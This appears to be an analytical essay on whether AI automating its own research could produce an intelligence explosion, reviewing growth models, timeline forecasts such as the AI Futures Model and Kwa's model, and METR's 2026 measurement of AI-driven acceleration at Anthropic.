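In 1985 Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, which halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

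Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After 45 months computers run at 16 times their original speed, and from then on their speed multiplies by 16 every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The table shows how much the minimum length of a round matters.

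| Shortest possible round | Time to a million-fold gain | Growth per year at the shortest round |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years | Reaches infinity at 4 years |
| 1 week | 4.2 years | About 5 × 10¹⁵× |
| 1 month | 5.1 years | 4,096× |
| 3 months | 7.8 years | 16× |

If each round of improvement takes at least a week, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, but the million-fold gain is delayed by less than three months. A three-month minimum delays it by almost four years.

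Growth falls back to an exponential only if each round still yields one doubling. Researchers who keep getting faster can do more thinking in each three-month round, so they might make larger improvements, and growth would then stay faster than exponential. But they might spend most of the round waiting for results. Ord finds a constant percentage gain per round plausible. If each round added only a constant amount, growth would slow to linear.

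He also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But improving the scaffold soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography would take decades.

### Waiting for the next model to train

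Training is the slow step most likely to matter in a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a frontier training run at about three months. It estimates that, without retraining, software must double roughly five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a company also has to halve the length of its training runs, or they will take up a growing share of each round. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. This raises the number of doublings from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

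Retraining slows acceleration more when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, with retraining it takes two, which halves the rate of acceleration.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research, with software doubling roughly once a month in the main version. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in the model at several rates of acceleration.

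| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over research while training runs are still long, so retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The earlier figure of 20% longer assumes that companies steadily shorten their runs as AI speeds up research, so the runs are already short by the time AI takes over. Retraining therefore slows a sudden explosion more than a gradual one.

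Companies had been making their training runs about 1.4× longer each year, and on that trend runs would last a full year by around 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A longer run gives them more training compute from the same chips. If algorithms improved much faster, companies would instead have reason to shorten their runs, because a model that took a year to train would be badly out of date when it was finished.

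Both of Forethought's calculations let retraining time shrink without limit, which Ord considers unrealistic. This may not matter much in practice. If training time halves with every six doublings of efficiency, cutting it from three months to one week takes about 22 doublings, so a one-week minimum would start to slow progress only after efficiency had risen more than four-million-fold. A one-month minimum would start to slow it after ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. Some improvements, including cheaper ways to run a finished model and many post-training methods, also don't require retraining from scratch.

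Other parts of the round could take longer than training. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points to the rising cost of validation, since a company has to check that each new model is better. Training data may also take longer to produce. Developers now rely heavily on text and demonstrations from human experts, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* notes that this supply runs out once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to make its own data. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

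A fixed delay also limits how quickly gains can compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology. Its version compares how much an advance in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the advance makes further progress. When the number is above 1, a small lead grows with each development cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a company's lead can at most double every six months, or grow 4× a year, no matter how much research the company does. To increase its lead faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or increase the gain from each one.

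Even with that limit, the transition can be very fast. Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay, using arbitrary capability thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence. Without feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from human level to superintelligence. With feedback too weak for gains to compound, it takes 53 years, and with the strongest feedback it takes about five months, which is less than the delay. He chose these settings to show the range of possible behaviour, so the figures are not forecasts.

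### How far algorithms can improve

No algorithm can get expert-level thinking out of a pocket calculator, so efficiency has a limit. An intelligence explosion would be the steep part of an S-curve, and its size would depend on how far efficiency is from that limit when the explosion starts.

Ord distinguishes several ceilings on progress, the highest being the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems. Progress could stop well below that, at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. Forecasts that assume that an explosion would end in near-perfect rationality ignore these lower ceilings. Some of them may be temporary, since in Burtsev's model a new research paradigm raises the ceiling and can start another burst of growth.

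Davidson and Houlden, at Forethought, tried to estimate how far efficiency could improve before progress stops. They started from human learning, using the same 10²⁴ FLOP as Cotra's lifetime anchor. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would need 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which would make it four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. To allow for error, they used a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

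Davidson and Houlden then estimated how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People see very little data for the size of their brains, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000. They spend only part of their time studying anything relevant to their work (a factor of 3 to 10), and much of what they study could be better presented (3 to 300). The brain also has physical constraints that software does not, such as slow signals and learning rules that depend only on neighbouring cells (3 to 100). Multiplying these by three smaller factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of this range to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

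Multiplied together, these guesses give a gain far larger than any on record. Davidson and Houlden found no documented improvement in training efficiency much bigger than a hundredfold gain that took three years. The range could also be too narrow. In Forethought's online discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers agreed that the real uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

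### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden used this ceiling in a simulation of how large and how fast a software intelligence explosion might be. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles overnight. To include the ceiling, the simulation lowers r by a constant amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software can improve no further.

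| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation draws the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution and the other three inputs from log-uniform ones, in which each doubling within the range has the same probability. The median speed-up of 8× is small for a workforce that does 900 times as much thinking. At the median settings, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8×, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5, to about 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose the lower figure to be cautious, and note that weaker AI would already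 have made many of the easy improvements.

The results are in years of AI progress at the recent rate. One year's progress corresponds to about a tenfold increase in effective compute, and software is assumed to have supplied half of that progress. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement.

| Amount of progress | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
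|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Adding retraining changes these figures by no more than about two percentage points. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before fully automating it, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because that version assumes higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

In the median case, little of the speed comes from software improvements accelerating further improvements. Because r starts at only 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the last. As software approaches its ceiling, r falls steadily towards zero. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after less than two orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress begins to slow. But an initial 8× speed-up would by itself produce eight years of software improvement in one year, or four years of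 overall progress. The 57% therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how much research a huge AI workforce could do on a fixed number of chips. Ten years of progress in one year, however, usually requires both high returns and a distant ceiling.

The simulation also fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute at 1, so it overestimates the pace of progress if the true value is lower. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting more than one significant figure. They are more confident that 30 years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a new paradigm that no longer depends on effective compute in the same way.

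### The next few orders of magnitude

Measurements of the first few rounds can't show whether progress would reach infinity, because that depends on what happens over an unlimited number of rounds. Ord points out that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is super-exponential but would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued. An r above 1 today is only weak evidence that acceleration will continue, because r can change. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests.

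The date of the milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute depends on how long the next ten doublings take. In Solomonoff's example, they take 4.0 years with no minimum doubling time and 5.3 years with a three-month minimum. The forecasts differ by only 15 months, even though growth without a minimum reaches infinity in finite time and growth with one becomes an ordinary exponential. Halving the length of the first doubling, while leaving the pattern of later ones unchanged, would bring the milestone forward by two years.

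Growth that never accelerates can also be disruptive. Research running steadily at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same factor to the 20th century and finds that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Benchmark scores cannot replace these figures, because a faster rise in scores could come from shorter rounds, larger gains per round, or both. If the rounds have been getting shorter, a forecaster who wants to extend the trend also needs to know how much shorter they can get.

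## Simulations that forecast dates with self-improvement included

To forecast a date, a model has to combine the growth of chips, the difficulty of research and the share of the work that AI can do. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* did this for the whole economy, while two newer models concentrate on AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 parameters and comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model with eight parameters, partly to find out whether the larger model's complexity was necessary.

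Both models advance in small time steps. At each step, research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and the resulting effective compute determines the share of research that AI can do in the next step. The forecasters run the simulation many times with inputs drawn from ranges and report the spread of dates.

### Automating coding

The first stage of the AI Futures Model ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff using 5% of the project's compute. The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this AI would need. They simulate how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and use the results to match each horizon on METR's chart with an amount of effective compute. They then extend that relationship to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need.

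Two judgements largely determine the forecast date. One is the required horizon, at 80% reliability. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put it at about 125 years of human work, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo put it at three years and later reduced that to one. The other is whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. The table shows how the two interact. It assumes a starting horizon of one hour, a first doubling that takes 5.5 months, steady growth in inputs and 2,000 working hours in a year. The 10% in the table is illustrative.

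| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Wait if all doublings take equally long | Wait if each is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 11 | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 125 working years | 18 | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

A 125-fold disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast date by less than a year if the doublings get shorter, and by more than three years if they don't. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after about four and a half years.

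Before the Automated Coder arrives, AI does a growing share of the coding. This share follows an S-curve against the logarithm of effective compute. The curve levels off at 105% so that the share reaches 100% at a finite level of compute. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.33, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit how much it speeds up coding overall.

Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but only up to a point. The core equations are

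Q = experiments completed, from X^0.65 and K^0.5

F = T × Q

dS/dt = F × S^(1−β)

E = C × S

Here X is experiment compute, K is coding labour from people and AI, T is the quality of the company's research judgement, and F is research effort. The third line is Jones's equation again. The exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling the number of coders has the same effect as doubling their speed. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute with an elasticity of about 0.87, so unlimited coding labour would not produce unlimited progress. The forecasters' 90% interval for the maximum speed-up runs from 2× to 201×.

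### Automating research judgement

The second stage concerns T, which the forecasters call "research taste". It covers choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Doubling researchers' taste doubles the progress a company makes from the same experiments.

The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and the taste of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and its judgement replaces that of any researcher it surpasses. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while the AI is better than only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on it. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes people unnecessary for AI research.

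These numbers are based on little data. The 3.7 is a judgement informed by a survey with 12 respondents. Kwa has also questioned extrapolating beyond the human range. If three standard deviations of taste multiply the value of research ideas by 3.7, then nine multiply it by about 50, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect near the human range.

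One commenter argued that researchers develop taste by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that it goes out of date as a field moves on. On this view, even an AI that had read every textbook would need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its taste current. In the AI Futures Model, taste depends on effective compute alone, so if the commenter is right, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the second stage more than the simulation shows.

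### When taste alone produces runaway growth

In the third stage AI does all the research, and coding matters less and less because experiments are the bottleneck. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and only taste improves. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then

growth of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find (m > β). The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m ÷ β plays the same role as the returns to research, r, in the earlier equations. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

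Lifland's median settings imply an m of about 0.25 and a β of about 0.32, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no singularity. But his ranges are wide, and 38% of the simulations have one. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the one before.

A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, because the growing supply of chips can sustain progress that would otherwise fade. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. With Lifland's settings, the median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was about five years.

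### The dates and the forecasters' adjustments

Under Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and extended the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%, because the model omits AI that helps to design and manufacture chips. Kokotajlo kept his model's median of late 2029 but widened the range on both sides.

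With its median settings, and with each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI assistance. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI systems would help over the next few years, partly because of a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and revised estimates of horizon growth account for about a year each.

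Outside critics found some of the problems. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out the bug and other errors. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months. Fixing everything titotal and another critic found moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

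In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table gives each forecaster's own median after adjustments.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's data. Both forecasters had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The medians ended up near where they had started, although the delay in 2025 had come mostly from correcting the model and the reversal came mostly from new measurements.

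### Replacing the horizon with uplift

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. It added two ways of estimating the compute needed for an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but they find it easier to say how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

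The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20×. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its estimate of the current uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR experiment, was 1.04×, which makes the wait 45 months. In an April survey, Anthropic staff put their own uplift at about 4×. A 4× start and the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecasters derived from such surveys give a wait of only nine months. Both uplift figures are likely to be wrong, because METR thought its experiment was biased downwards and employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

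In the full model, uplift minus 1 doubles faster as AI approaches full automation of coding. A reader of the project's website reported that Kokotajlo's uplift-based median there was October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. The revision also made the simulation wait for new models to train, which reduced the chance of a very fast transition to superintelligence. It clarified that the forecasts assume companies go as fast as they technically can, so a government slowdown would not count as a failed prediction.

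### Eight parameters instead of 33

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, as Kwa titled his research note, does not use time horizons at all. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log C × S − log E½))

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks AI can do, and σ is the logistic function. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The exponents α and ζ are the weights on labour and compute.

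As in Davidson's report, L is divided by 1 − f because people can concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. At 99% automation, those tasks each get a hundred times as much labour. Kwa assumes that AI never does its tasks more slowly than people do theirs, so AI's output does not appear in the equation.

He based the ranges on other models and on conversations with colleagues:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
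| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1 ÷ v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α ÷ (α + ζ), labour's share of the weight | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |

Efficiency initially grows 5× a year. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2× a year, with growth slowing gradually after that.

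Kwa puts the median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research in late 2032, though he gives mid-2032 elsewhere in his note. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa chose several assumptions to be cautious: AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it, no amount of progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and research taste does not improve separately. Because of the last assumption, he offers the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of what happens afterwards.

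In his sensitivity analysis, β and 1 ÷ v matter much more than the other inputs. The second determines how much more effective compute the next step of automation takes. Setting β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034. Changing 1 ÷ v alone delays it past 2036 only if the value exceeds 3.6. At 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation requires 37 times more effective compute. Labour's share has little effect because compute and automated labour both grow quickly, so their relative weights make little difference.

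### How far the feedback moves the date

The clearest published comparison uses the old *AI 2027* model. When one researcher ran its code without the speed-ups from AI assistance, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from about the start of 2029 to March 2031. Including those speed-ups therefore brought the date forward by roughly two years, but the model's makers now think it overstated their effect.

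Kwa did not publish such a comparison, but one can be calculated from his equations. The calculation below, which is not a METR result, sets every input to the middle of its range (α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69, β = 0.65 and 1 ÷ v = 2.85) and starts with AI doing 37.5% of research tasks. In one run AI's contribution to research grows, while in the other it stays at its January 2026 level, so that later AI can do more of the tasks but does not speed up research any further. In both runs, 99% automation requires about two million times the effective compute of January 2026.

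| | AI's help grows | AI's help frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Date of 99% automation | Early 2033 | Late 2033 |
| Growth in compute by then | 280× | 450× |
| Growth in efficiency by then | 7,500× | 4,600× |

The feedback shortens a wait of nearly eight years by about nine months. By the time AI can do 99% of the tasks, the remaining ones get 62 times as much labour as they did at the start. But labour's exponent is only 0.21, so research goes just 2.4 times as fast, and only at the end. With labour's share at the top of its range and β at the bottom, the date is much earlier even without the feedback, which then moves it forward by about 13 months, from late 2030 to late 2029.

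Kwa's equations also rule out runaway growth on a fixed supply of chips. When AI does nearly all the work, 1 ÷ (1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so efficiency accelerates only if α × v is greater than β. In his ranges, α × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so this condition is never met. His model reaches near-total automation in the early 2030s mainly because companies keep adding chips and researchers, and because efficiency was already growing 5× a year. Most of the forecast therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

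The feedback has a larger effect on the years after automation. In the AI Futures Model, improvement in research taste separates simulations that reach superintelligence within months from those that take a decade. Kokotajlo acknowledges that this part of the forecast has the least evidence, and he trusts the model less on how fast the transition goes than on when it begins.

### Too many guesses

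titotal's broader complaint was that people should not make life decisions on the basis of a model with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a successful test against data. The forecasters reply that someone deciding whether to start law school is already relying on some view of when AI will transform the economy, even if only by ignoring the possibility. They think intuition combined with a model does better than intuition alone, and they don't ask anyone to trust the model completely.

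This is a good defence of building the model, but it gives no reason to believe any particular date the model forecasts. Historical tests can't provide one yet either. Kwa thinks a test on pre-2026 data is probably infeasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025 and AI's contribution to that research is the main thing the model is meant to predict.

Agreement between methods is weaker support than it appears. The forecasters were encouraged that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but they chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland also saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift parameters. Kwa's model gives similar dates too, but it shares the AI Futures Model's basic structure and takes several ranges from the same circle of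 researchers. Its results still show that most of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters aren't needed to reach the early 2030s.

### Horizons of a hundred years

No one has measured AI on a task that takes a person three years, let alone 125. It isn't clear what success on such a task would mean, since people on long projects get feedback from managers and colleagues. Kwa argued that AI would need a far shorter horizon than either to take over most coding. He found that changing only the assumption about whether doublings get easier could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so he left horizons out of his model.

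The AI Futures Project gives two arguments for shrinking doublings. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to rise faster than exponentially at some point. Second, the skills needed for a 1,000-year task and a 2,000-year task are nearly the same, so late doublings should be easier than early ones.

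The argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but the bend could be gradual or sudden, and could come well after coding is automated. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader raised the subtler objection that an infinite horizon describes how METR's scale relates to capability. Stretching the scale doesn't make AI better at coding any sooner, so it shouldn't by itself bring forward the Automated Coder's arrival. Lifland answered that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI could replace programmers. That is reasonable, but the date then depends on both the required horizon and the shape of the curve, and neither is known. The move to uplift in August was partly a concession to this problem.

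Uplift is also an imperfect measure of progress toward full automation. Even if AI made every programmer 20 times as fast, a company might still need programmers to tell the AI what to do. The forecasters expect AI to continuously take over more of the work until none is left for people. Revenue is a less direct proxy, because a company can sell more of the same AI, or lose sales to competitors while its AI improves.

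### Better models or bigger bills

Another objection is that some recent progress came from spending more compute on each answer. A company has to pay for that gain again every time it uses the model. One critic suggested that an Automated Coder might exist in 2031 but cost too much to use before 2035.

Lifland replied that the model's forecast for that Automated Coder would be 2035, because by definition it can use only 5% of the company's compute. He also doubted that inference explains much of the progress. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o stopped improving at a time horizon of roughly ten minutes however much text it was allowed to write, while GPT-5 passed two hours. On the harder tasks, no practical amount of extra inference would have made GPT-4o match GPT-5.

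That answers the claim that inference compute alone produced the gains, but the growth rate could still be temporary if it reflects the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Lifland said he allowed for this by assuming a slower doubling time than the latest data showed. In April he shortened that doubling time to 4.5 months, which reduced the allowance.

### The forecasts against events in 2026

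The December forecasters underestimated how fast horizons would grow. A doubling time of 5.5 months implies about a fourfold increase over the 11 months to November 2026, while the 3.6 months that Faisal reported implies eightfold. Kokotajlo had thought that a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not, but none had appeared. He had also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, and METR's warning in May about readings above 16 hours justified that concern.

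Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, though the gap is smaller than its critics expected. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had gone at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group assessed its own predictions and chose which measures to include, but it did count clear misses, such as a prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

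There has been less time to test Kwa's model. With every input at its midpoint, it implies that AI multiplied research labour by about 2.0 in August 2026 and 2.3 in December. The August update cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research as a whole, which is somewhat lower. But Kwa's range for January was already as wide as 1.33 to 2, so one such estimate can't count against the model. His assumption that compute would grow 2.6× a year is close to Epoch AI's October estimate of 2.5× for new computing capacity.

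The earliest forecast dates are starting to arrive. Kokotajlo's uplift-based range gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026. That month, none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although those tasks covered more than coding. Naam's comparison also suggests that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends imply. Kokotajlo and Lifland were still about as far apart in August as before, which Lifland found somewhat concerning. AI Futures Project attributes much of the gap to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while the progress feels slower to Lifland.

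## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

The forecasters who switched from time horizons to uplift needed to know how much AI already speeds up research, and the estimates they had ranged from almost nothing to 4×. In November 2026 METR published a much more detailed study of one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

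The data included unreleased Anthropic models. METR placed each one on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to these models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

### About twice the earlier rate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

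| Calculation | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5×–2.8×) |
| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1×–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the fit. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, produce the wider range of 1.1× to 2.9×. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 may also exaggerate the later increase. METR suggested that the 1.4× could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'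 models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the 80% as tentative. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

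AI was still mostly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A model of self-improvement needs these inputs, so outsiders can check such a model's output against METR's conclusion but cannot use the redacted evidence to improve its equations.

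Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities work and safety work, so there is no outside confirmation of that division.

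### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

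In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

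In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought the company already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

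The measured acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the method of analysis, so it is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97× from 2×. This is less of a problem than it could be because, under the policy's wording, expecting a doubling is enough.

### A larger training run or a lasting change

AECI jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, Anthropic might not be able to keep repeating it. At the time, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.86× if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28× if it began with Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research.

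Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what the long-run trend in training compute implied for a leading model at that date. METR's data on training compute also suggest that Mythos was no larger than expected, although an average trend can hide the difference between one large model and several smaller ones released around the same time.

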